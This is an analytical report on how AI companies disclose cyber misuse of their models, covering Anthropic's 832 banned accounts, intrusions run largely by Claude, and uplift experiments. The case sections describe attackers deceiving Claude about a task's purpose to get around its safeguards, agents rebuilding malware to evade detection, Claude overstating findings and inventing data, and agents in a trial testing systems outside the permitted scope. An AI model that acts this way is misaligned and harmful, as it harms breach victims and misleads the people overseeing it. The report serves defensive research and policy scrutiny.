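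By September 2026, Google was reporting attempts to automate more of an intrusion. A China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would automate the early stages (Riley, 2026, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*). The group never finished the system, and Google shut down the assets connected with the attempt. Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

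Its tone had changed ten weeks later, when Google Threat Intelligence Group published the newest edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on November 16 with the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reported for The Hill that Google's analysts now put the threat at "Stage 5", at which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google said in a statement that attackers' systems continuously scan software updates, work out which flaw each update repaired and build an attack on it, all without human involvement. Presumably people still choose the targets or supervise the operation, since Stage 5 includes a human operator. The report covers other companies' tools as well as Gemini, so the new stage does not measure what Gemini supplied.

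John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, said that the attacks use no groundbreaking methods but exploit unpatched flaws much faster and on a much larger scale. This is a good reason to distrust "no novel capabilities" as a measure of harm. A company that takes two weeks to install an update is in far more danger if attackers can build an exploit in a day instead of a month, even though every step of the attack is familiar.

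### What the two companies disclose

OpenAI reports more about how its model responded to the requests, while Google reports more about the attackers and their tools. Neither company gives enough information to calculate how often its safeguards worked. The table compares OpenAI's malware cases from October 2025 with Google's report from May 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Names some refused categories, such as exploits and keyloggers, without counts | Reports none for the Gemini cases described here |
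| Help supplied | Lists categories of code and text for each cluster | Gives the purpose of the requests, but seldom the content of the replies |
| Bans | Closed all linked accounts, number not given | Disabled "assets" in some cases, number not given |
| Later changes | Uses findings to improve detection and model behaviour, with no specific change named | Uses findings to improve classifiers and models, with no specific change named |

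The difference in the first two rows matters most for judging the models. OpenAI's list shows that ChatGPT refused a request for a keylogger but wrote code for extracting passwords, so readers can judge whether it drew the line in a sensible place. They can't judge Gemini this way from Google's account of APT27, which doesn't include whether Gemini wrote most of the application, helped with a few functions or refused some requests. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse.

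Both companies are vague about later changes. Google (2026) announced in February that it had strengthened its security controls and Gemini models against misuse, but it didn't specify which requests Gemini now handles differently, and OpenAI is no more specific. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a new filter would help people avoid it. But the companies could publish refusal rates on a fixed set of requests before and after a change without revealing how the filter works.

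### What outsiders cannot check

Neither the companies nor anyone else knows how many attackers go unnoticed. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including some used for propaganda and scams. A rise in that number could mean more misuse or better detection. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them, but it can count only the scams it recognises.

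The attackers in these reports may also be less careful than those the reports miss. The Russian-speaking users posted about their work in a Telegram channel that OpenAI could read. A more disciplined group would not do that and might also get more out of the model. Each company may see only part of an operation, because attackers divide their work between providers. The Chinese-language group looked into automating its phishing with DeepSeek, and Google found state-linked hackers pooling accounts from several providers.

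OpenAI and Google publish only summaries and a few excerpts of attackers' conversations with their chatbots, so outsiders can't tell how many times a user tried before getting an answer, how much of the final code came from the model, or whether a reported refusal came from the model or from a block by the provider. The companies have good reasons not to publish the complete records, which would contain attack content and possibly victims' data, but independent reviewers could examine them in confidence.

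The attackers' identity is somewhat easier to check. Two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had separately described hacking groups whose activity matched that of the Chinese-language accounts. Someone had registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some of the code the users worked on with ChatGPT resembled malware both companies had already analysed. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had found real attackers, but it doesn't show how much of their malware ChatGPT wrote.

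## The 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The paper gives figures for the accounts as a group but very little about individual ones, while OpenAI and Google describe a few cases each and give almost no numbers.

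Anthropic banned other accounts for the same reason during that year. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to identify the user's methods, and they don't give the total, so 832 could be most of the banned accounts or a small fraction. This choice probably favours heavy users, because someone who asked for one phishing email leaves less to classify than someone who spent a week building malware.

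For each account, the researchers summarized the user's activity and matched the attack methods in it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behavior that security teams use as a shared vocabulary. The catalogue has 14 broad categories, called tactics, each containing more specific techniques. The tactics roughly follow the course of an attack, from researching a target to stealing data or doing damage. Across the 832 accounts, the researchers observed 13,873 actions, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

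The word "action" is slightly misleading. The total averages 16.7 actions per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so the researchers seem to have counted each technique about once per account, however often the user used it. If so, a person who asked for help with malware on one afternoon would be counted the same as a person who asked every day for a month.

### What the banned users wanted

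Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. The table lists the most common purposes and, for comparison, one that usually comes much later in an attack. An account can appear in several rows.

| Purpose | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities of any kind | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Developing malware, the main part of the row above | 67.3% (560) |
| Disguising code or files | 64.7% |
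| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Interfering with security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network already entered | 6.5% (54) |

Avoiding detection was the most common tactic overall, and 84.4% of the accounts used Claude for it in some form. The last row shows lateral movement, which means going from the first machine an attacker controls to others on the same network. Lateral movement, stealing data, gaining extra privileges and doing final damage together made up only 8.7% of all observed actions.

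Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models mainly before they get into a network and less once inside. That may be true, but the figures would look much the same if most of these people never got into a network. The study doesn't report how many did. If only 100 of the 832 had broken in, for example, the 54 users who asked for help with lateral movement would be more than half of those who had any use for it.

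The study also doesn't report how many requests Claude refused. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecommunications company's annual report on data breaches, analysed 11 months of the same data and says the users "sought AI assistance" with these techniques. It is safer to read the 69% as the share of users who sought help than as the share for whom Claude built something. As with Google's reports, readers can't tell how much help the attackers got.

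Four in five of the users misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Selection may have raised this share too, because a long session with a coding agent leaves a fuller record than a short chat. Even so, misusing a coding agent is very different from getting code fragments from a chatbot, as users did in 2023.

### How the risk score works

Anthropic also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score, and sorted the results into low, medium, high and critical risk. The score is the sum of three parts, and Guru and colleagues give the maximum for each:

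- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence suggests about them, and how they try to avoid detection.
- The model's contribution, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could help with the harm requested and which product the user chose. Coding agents and the programming interface earn the most points, because they can automate actions.
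- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply factors like these, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks something essential will fail. But Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserve a defender's attention, and a person with working malware deserves it even if they haven't found a victim yet. Three invented accounts illustrate the difference.

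| Invented account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong malware, no known victim | 28 | 30 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| B: strong malware, known victim | 28 | 30 | 20 | 78 | 16,800 |
| C: weaker malware, known victim | 18 | 20 | 20 | 58 | 7,200 |

Multiplication ranks account A at the bottom, level with someone who has done nothing, because the investigators know of no victim. Addition gives it 58 points, only 20 fewer than account B. (In practice A would probably get some impact points too, since the score counts potential consequences.) The drawback of addition is that A and C get the same score, although C has harmed somebody and A, as far as anyone knows, has not.

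The score ranks cases by how concerning they are, and Guru and colleagues are clear that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It doesn't measure uplift either, although they sometimes write as if it did. Investigators are supposed to consider consequences attributable to the AI's involvement, but that is hard to judge without knowing what the same person would have managed alone. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) treats uplift separately, as the additional harm an attacker caused by using AI, in speed, scale and depth.

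The risk score adds more product points for coding agents than for the chat window, yet users who used only coding agents and users who used only chat had statistically indistinguishable risk. Either the product points are too few to matter, or the chat users gained more points elsewhere in the score.

### Whether attackers became more dangerous

In its summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic concludes that "malicious actors are using AI in ways that make them more dangerous." Its most striking evidence is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

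Nearly all of these accounts were medium risk. Verizon had data on 793 accounts, and fewer than 1%, at most seven, had a high or critical rating. The twelfth month added only 39 accounts to the study. The rise is therefore almost entirely a shift from low to medium, and the percentages don't show how much the scores changed. If the boundary were at 45, an account at 47 would count as medium and one at 43 as low, though the two users might be almost equally dangerous.

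The change in what users asked for is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how Anthropic awards points. Attempts to list the accounts inside a network, which attackers normally make after breaking in, rose 8.9% between the two halves, and automated data theft rose 6.2%. Phishing fell 8.6% and the development of new capabilities fell 12%. All four changes fit Anthropic's view that attackers are using AI in later stages of their operations.

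The changes are also small. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and Guru and colleagues write that the most common techniques barely changed in frequency. Changes of around a tenth seem unlikely to explain a 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts. If each half contained about 416 accounts, that rise amounts to roughly 94 more accounts at medium risk or above. Lateral movement, the technique most closely associated with high scores, can't explain it either, because only 54 users asked for help with it in the whole year.

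Some of the rise may have come from improvements in Claude rather than changes in the attackers. The second part of the score depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic released stronger models during the year, so the same request could have earned more points in February 2026 than in April 2025. The danger may still have grown in that case, because the attackers had a better tool.

Better detection is the most awkward explanation for Anthropic, which accepts that it may have contributed. For example, 100 attackers could behave the same way in both halves of the year. In the first half, Anthropic might notice that 25 of them were writing malware but miss their later questions about a victim's network. If it noticed both in the second half, all 25 would move from low to medium. The share of riskier accounts would rise by 25 percentage points, slightly more than the increase Anthropic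 found, even though none of the attackers had become more dangerous. Better detection could also lower the share if it led Anthropic to catch more minor offenders, so the direction of the error isn't certain.

According to Verizon, Anthropic's risk ratings are based partly on the number of detection hits on an account. If so, a more sensitive classifier would raise some users' ratings even though their behaviour had not changed.

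Like OpenAI's and Google's reports, the study covers only people the company caught, and the attackers it missed may have changed differently. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising percentage isn't enough to show that. If Anthropic had caught 200 riskier accounts out of 600 in one period and 168 out of 300 in the next, the share of riskier accounts would have risen from 33% to 56% while their number fell.

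Anthropic also scored its own cases, and Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and their use of tools. Outside experts did not check the results as they did for 3R-Bench, though nothing suggests that the company inflated them. Independent reviewers could fairly easily score a random sample of accounts from both halves without knowing the dates, using only evidence that the older detection systems would have caught. If the gap between the halves remained, most of these doubts would disappear.

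### Skill as a warning sign

Anthropic also argues that attackers no longer need much skill to run complex operations. The least skilled users in the study tried about 16 techniques on average, not many fewer than the roughly 20 tried by the most skilled. Skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the other points. Removing skill from the score left the six highest-ranked accounts in the same order.

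This suggests that security teams should stop treating a long list of techniques as evidence of expertise. Guru and colleagues note that five years ago, 16 techniques might have pointed to a mature, well-funded group. But asking a chatbot about 16 techniques is much easier than carrying them out, and the study doesn't report how often a novice's attempt worked. A person's skill is also hard to judge from a conversation in which the model does most of the work, because an expert handing over a routine job may type the same short instruction as a beginner.

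The number of techniques doesn't fully reflect risk at the top of the scale either. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The group stood out because it had Claude carry out many stages of the operation in sequence, with little human direction. ATT&CK has no category for this, and Anthropic is discussing how to add one with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue.

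### What Verizon found in the breach data

Verizon could compare Anthropic's accounts with its own collection of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a system that users sought help with, but the share of breaches that began with phishing has barely changed for several years. Verizon suggests that AI may be helping weaker groups write in better English without making their emails succeed more often against companies. Its data doesn't cover fraud against individuals, so it would not include the older people in the Reuters test.

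Exploits look more worrying. They made up 32% of the entry techniques in Anthropic's data, and exploiting vulnerabilities has become the most common way in among Verizon's breaches, at 31%. The similar percentages don't show that AI caused the rise. The breach data ends in November 2025, months before the account data does, and companies had also become slower to fix critical flaws, taking a median of 43 days, up from 32.

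The banned users mostly asked for things that defenders have seen many times. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the median technique already appeared in 55 known examples of malware, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one example or none. This comparison would miss a completely new technique, since Anthropic sorted everything into existing categories. It also can't detect greater speed, which John Hultquist of Google considers the main change.

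The evidence supports a modest version of Anthropic's claim, that some attackers had begun to use Claude for work inside networks and were probably doing so more often by early 2026. The rise from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of how much more dangerous they had become.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic says it used the findings to update its classifiers and expand its probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) to catch the techniques most common among high-scoring users. It is also developing ways to recognise a model that carries out many steps by itself or chooses its next target, since a list of techniques doesn't capture this behaviour. On its most capable models, automatic safeguards now block requests for prohibited work such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Riskier dual-use work goes through the Cyber Verification Program.

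This is more specific than what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their own changes, because it names some of the blocked categories. But Anthropic gives no figures from before and after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 560 malware developers the new safeguards would have stopped. The changes will also complicate any repeat of the study, because classifiers that are more sensitive to high-risk techniques will detect more of them, and next year's scores could rise for that reason alone.

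## The intrusions carried out with Claude, 2025 to 2026

The espionage group that scored 100 in Anthropic's study of banned accounts used Claude to break into networks, with people stepping in only occasionally. Anthropic has described several such intrusions since August 2025. The attackers include a lone extortionist, members of a criminal collective, and groups that appear to work for states.

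In these cases Claude carried out steps of the attack itself, rather than only supplying text. It ran a command, read the result and picked the next command, sometimes for hours, and some of the commands ran on the victims' machines. The provider can interrupt such an attack by cutting off access to the model, as with PROMPTSPY, the Android malware that relied on Gemini.

### August 2025: the extortion of 17 organisations

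Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies.

The criminal gave Claude written guidance on preferred methods and misled it about the purpose of the work. Claude made many of the decisions within that guidance, such as how to get into a network and which data to copy. It read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand from each, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands in the notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic writes elsewhere in its report that some demands exceeded $500,000. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and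 export-controlled documents.

Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. By then the criminal had taken data from several victims. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of them paid. The ransom note and other documents in its report are simulations. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't examine the original material.

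Anthropic concluded that one person can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. That is plausible here, mainly because a lone criminal without Claude would probably not have had time to read the accounts of so many organisations and set a different price for each.

### November 2025: a suspected Chinese state campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

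The attackers chose the targets, built the software that directed several copies of Claude Code, and deceived the model about what the work was for. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. It needed a person's approval before exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, or removing the data at the end. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

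Those decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. In both, the operator accounted for about 3% to 5% of the combined time.

In the full report, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In the announcement, it wrote 80% to 90% of "the campaign", which is a bigger claim because a campaign also includes choosing the targets and building the software. Anthropic also wrote at first in the announcement that Claude made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this a day later to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

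Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it told them, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors may be one reason the attackers broke into only a handful of their 30 targets, but Anthropic doesn't make that connection, and human hackers often fail too.

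Anthropic spent ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early. Earlier detection matters because an attacker who can copy a database in a few hours can do a lot of damage in ten days.

### What the critics doubted

Many security specialists were unimpressed by the November report. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) described a common complaint that the role of AI in the attacks was unclear. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that experts thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated Claude's autonomy and played down the human role. The researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers weren't inventing anything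 new.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released many such models, so LeCun wasn't a neutral observer either. The Stack, which reported his remark, also quoted a complaint that Anthropic's piece was entirely about what its AI could do in an intrusion and didn't help defenders.

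The criticism about autonomy is partly right. Anthropic called the attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale" in a report that also lists the points where people had to approve the next step. Outsiders also can't check the 80% to 90% figure without the logs.

Beaumont's objection is also true. Anthropic itself reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. But Anthropic's main claim was about how much labour the attackers saved, and they could save labour without new methods. The complaint about defenders was fair at the time, because the November report contained no technical details that security teams could search for in their own networks. Anthropic's next major report included such details for several cases.

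### Russian espionage

Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical of misuse.

The attackers in the cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their safeguards. Limited availability is probably part of the reason too, since Fable 5 had been out for less than three months when the period ended and access to Mythos was restricted.

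One case involved a group whose behaviour matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. It focused mainly on Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats, and on companies that make military drones. Anthropic's count of more than 20 organisations includes some that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance, so CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) slightly overstates the campaign's reach when it reports that more than 20 were "hit".

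The confirmed damage was still considerable. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also stole from a government technology authority in North Africa, taking more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

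According to Anthropic, a person made each decision about whom to target. Under that person's direction, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords, moved through networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some jobs ran without human involvement. AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and rebuilt it if they had.

This last job worries Anthropic most, because a new detection used to force attackers to spend time and money. The company concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round detections faster than defenders develop them, but it gives no figures for how long the rebuilt malware stayed undetected. As in its other cases, Anthropic disrupted the activity, used it to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry where appropriate.

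### A Chinese group that included students

Another group consisted of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive security job at another. Anthropic describes the two students as members of a larger team, although news coverage made the case sound like their work alone. It calls the operation espionage and says some of the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't say that the Chinese state was in charge.

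The group targeted about fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, healthcare, finance and government. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also gained access to a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them.

Claude also searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, often while the operators were away. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. A model can easily produce a long list of suspected flaws, so some of these may not have been real. However, Anthropic reports that the group used its own laboratory to confirm several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product, and that it developed working exploits for several families of network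 and security equipment.

The people in the group mostly developed the system, used its output and took part in the intrusions themselves. Anthropic writes that they did this hands-on work only against victims in China. If that is correct, the automated part of the operation presumably carried out the theft from the Southeast Asian agency, but the report doesn't explain this. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to detect related activity.

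### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several groups of users that it suspects are affiliates. Each group had its own tools and methods, but they all pursued the same aims.

This operation did the most widespread damage of the three. The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. They reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also told an energy company that they could control the chargers in its customers' homes, though Anthropic reports this only as the attackers' claim.

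Breaches of companies that provide software to other companies also exposed their customers' data. After one such breach, an affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, which exposed data from thousands of customer organisations, Claude helped the attacker understand the provider's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk.

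The affiliates often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding valuable data with a stolen password, and let it work out the rest. Anthropic believes the affiliates often didn't understand the systems they were in. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the affiliates, added measures to detect them in future, and worked with victims, authorities and industry partners. Bans have limited effect on this group because some of its members also ran attacks through AI access stolen from Anthropic's customers.

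### How much skill the attackers needed

Anthropic's own cases are mixed evidence for the argument in its September report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." The Russian group resembles one of the most capable espionage groups in the world. Anthropic described the suspected Chinese state group of 2025 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. At least one of the students in Changsha was close to a professional career in hacking. Even the extortionist of August 2025 knew enough to give Claude a list of preferred methods.

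Anthropic's best example is a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable database of people linked to a political movement, with tens of millions of rows. A year earlier this would probably have needed a team. But the case doesn't show whether the activist was a novice or an expert who got more done with Claude.

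The cases are therefore stronger evidence that Claude saves attackers work than that it adds to their skill. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it writes that the methods were familiar but the economics have changed. It also warns against equating autonomy with harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

Saving labour is part of uplift, but the share of work that AI did doesn't measure the saving, which depends on how the attackers would have done the work otherwise. Suppose a campaign involves 100 hours of tactical work and Claude does 85 of them. If people would have done all 100 hours by hand, the same team can now run nearly seven campaigns in the time one used to take. But if older automated tools would have done 70 of those hours anyway, Claude cuts the human work from 30 hours to 15, so the team can run only two. Anthropic doesn't publish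 the comparison that would show which case is closer to the truth, but researchers have tried to make it by experiment.

### Experiments with and without AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a randomised trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people received security challenges that made up three complete attacks on practice systems. Half of them could use AI models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

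Most of the differences could have been due to chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this result was not statistically significant either. AI helped novices most with the first tasks, which suggests that it was more useful for getting started than for completing later steps.

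This doesn't show that AI was useless. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it, so those attacks couldn't reveal a difference between the groups. Safeguards also reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more further attempts.

The trial, which ended in January 2026, gave participants eight hours and a chatbot. Its results were out of date by the summer. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human supervisor had little to do except deal with stalled processes.

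The follow-up used better models and also replaced the chatbot with an agent, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the change. The practice systems also had no defenders to notice and respond to attacks. The follow-up is still the strongest evidence for Anthropic's claim about skill, because anyone who can install Claude Code could have done the same. The case reports are much weaker evidence because the attackers' abilities are unknown.

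Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, compared people who used an AI agent with people who had no AI. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Each participant had eight hours to test an identical copy of a practice network. Experts checked the reported weaknesses and gave points by severity.

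| | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Mean number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found a weakness on an internal system | 13 people | 3 people |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 people | 2 people |

The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, a large effect for such a small study. But the best score came from someone without AI, so a very good tester can still beat an ordinary one who has an agent.

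The AI group used Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, not with Claude. Yu and colleagues chose that model partly because it rarely interrupted authorised testing for safety reasons. Their result is therefore closer to what an attacker gains from a model that rarely refuses, and the gain might be smaller with a stricter model.

The agent also worked alone in one run. It scored 76, above the average of the people with AI, but found nothing on the internal systems. It kept working on one target despite making little further progress. A participant whose agent got stuck on the same target sent it back to a different one, which eventually led into the internal network. A single run can't support a firm conclusion, but this one fits Anthropic's cases, in which attackers left most of the work to Claude but chose the targets themselves.

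In its reports, the agent sometimes overstated what an attack had achieved or named the wrong machine. Claude made similar errors in the 2025 espionage campaign. Experts rejected 25.5% of the AI group's claimed findings. The study's totals imply a figure of about 19% for the people without AI, so errors were somewhat more common with AI. Straying outside the permitted area is a serious fault in a penetration tester. Criminals have no such limit, although the extra activity might make them easier to notice.

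It remains unclear who benefits most from current AI agents. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than experienced people, but results from a competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggested the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) covered the competition's 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The organisers did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. RAND's trial had a better design but tested older chatbots.

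### Warnings from governments and companies

Officials and companies have made stronger statements than these experiments can support. On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

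The agencies may have seen secret evidence, so their judgement deserves some weight. But they published no data with it, so nobody outside can check how they arrived at a forecast of months. Their advice consists of familiar measures, such as installing updates faster, replacing unsupported systems and limiting who has access, which would be worthwhile even if the forecast were wrong.

An industry letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, followed on August 27. It had more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months.

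The letter contains no measurements either, and doesn't define how many attacks would count as far more widespread. The signatories also have a commercial interest in one of their recommendations, giving defenders more AI tools. The letter is a forecast, so it shouldn't count as further evidence that uplift has already happened, though the signatories may well be right, and they know their unreleased models better than anyone else.

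### What the law requires Anthropic to report

Anthropic published all three case reports voluntarily. It says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, but it decides which cases to describe, when to publish them and how much detail to include.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a government agency. They have 15 days from discovery, or less if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law took effect after the two cases from 2025, and it probably doesn't cover the later ones either.

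The reason is the definition of an incident. Theft or misuse of a model's own files, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other events qualify mainly by causing harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic reports nothing on that scale in these cases. Copying the records of tens of millions of airline passengers would be a very serious breach, but it isn't clearly property damage. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count.

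A cyberattack also falls under the definition only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The attackers in Anthropic's cases chose their targets and often approved important steps, so a lawyer could argue that the criminals themselves provided oversight. *California SB 53* (2025) also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information available in much the same form from other public sources. The second exclusion resembles OpenAI's argument that its models gave attackers nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere.

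New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). It doesn't apply to any of these cases because they happened earlier. New York has largely followed California's approach, so a similar data theft in 2027 would probably not be reportable there either, unless it caused far more harm.

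Aguirre and colleagues instead recommend requiring developers to report how much their models could help attackers. They also want AI companies and security teams to build a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to actual attacks. Researchers could then compare what an attacker asked a model to do with what happened to the victim. Anthropic's case reports allow this comparison only where the company has chosen to describe both.

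## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: limited release, blocking by category and a reported failure

The attackers in Anthropic's case reports used Claude models that any customer could sign up for. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at breaking into software, only to selected organisations for defensive work. In June it offered the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with automatic blocks on most offensive security work. Three days later a US government order led the company to withdraw Fable 5.

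### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the restricted release on April 7. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in widely used software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

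Anthropic believed Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It also expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to people who would not handle them safely, so defenders needed a head start. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to offer equally strong models to everyone once safeguards could block their most dangerous answers.

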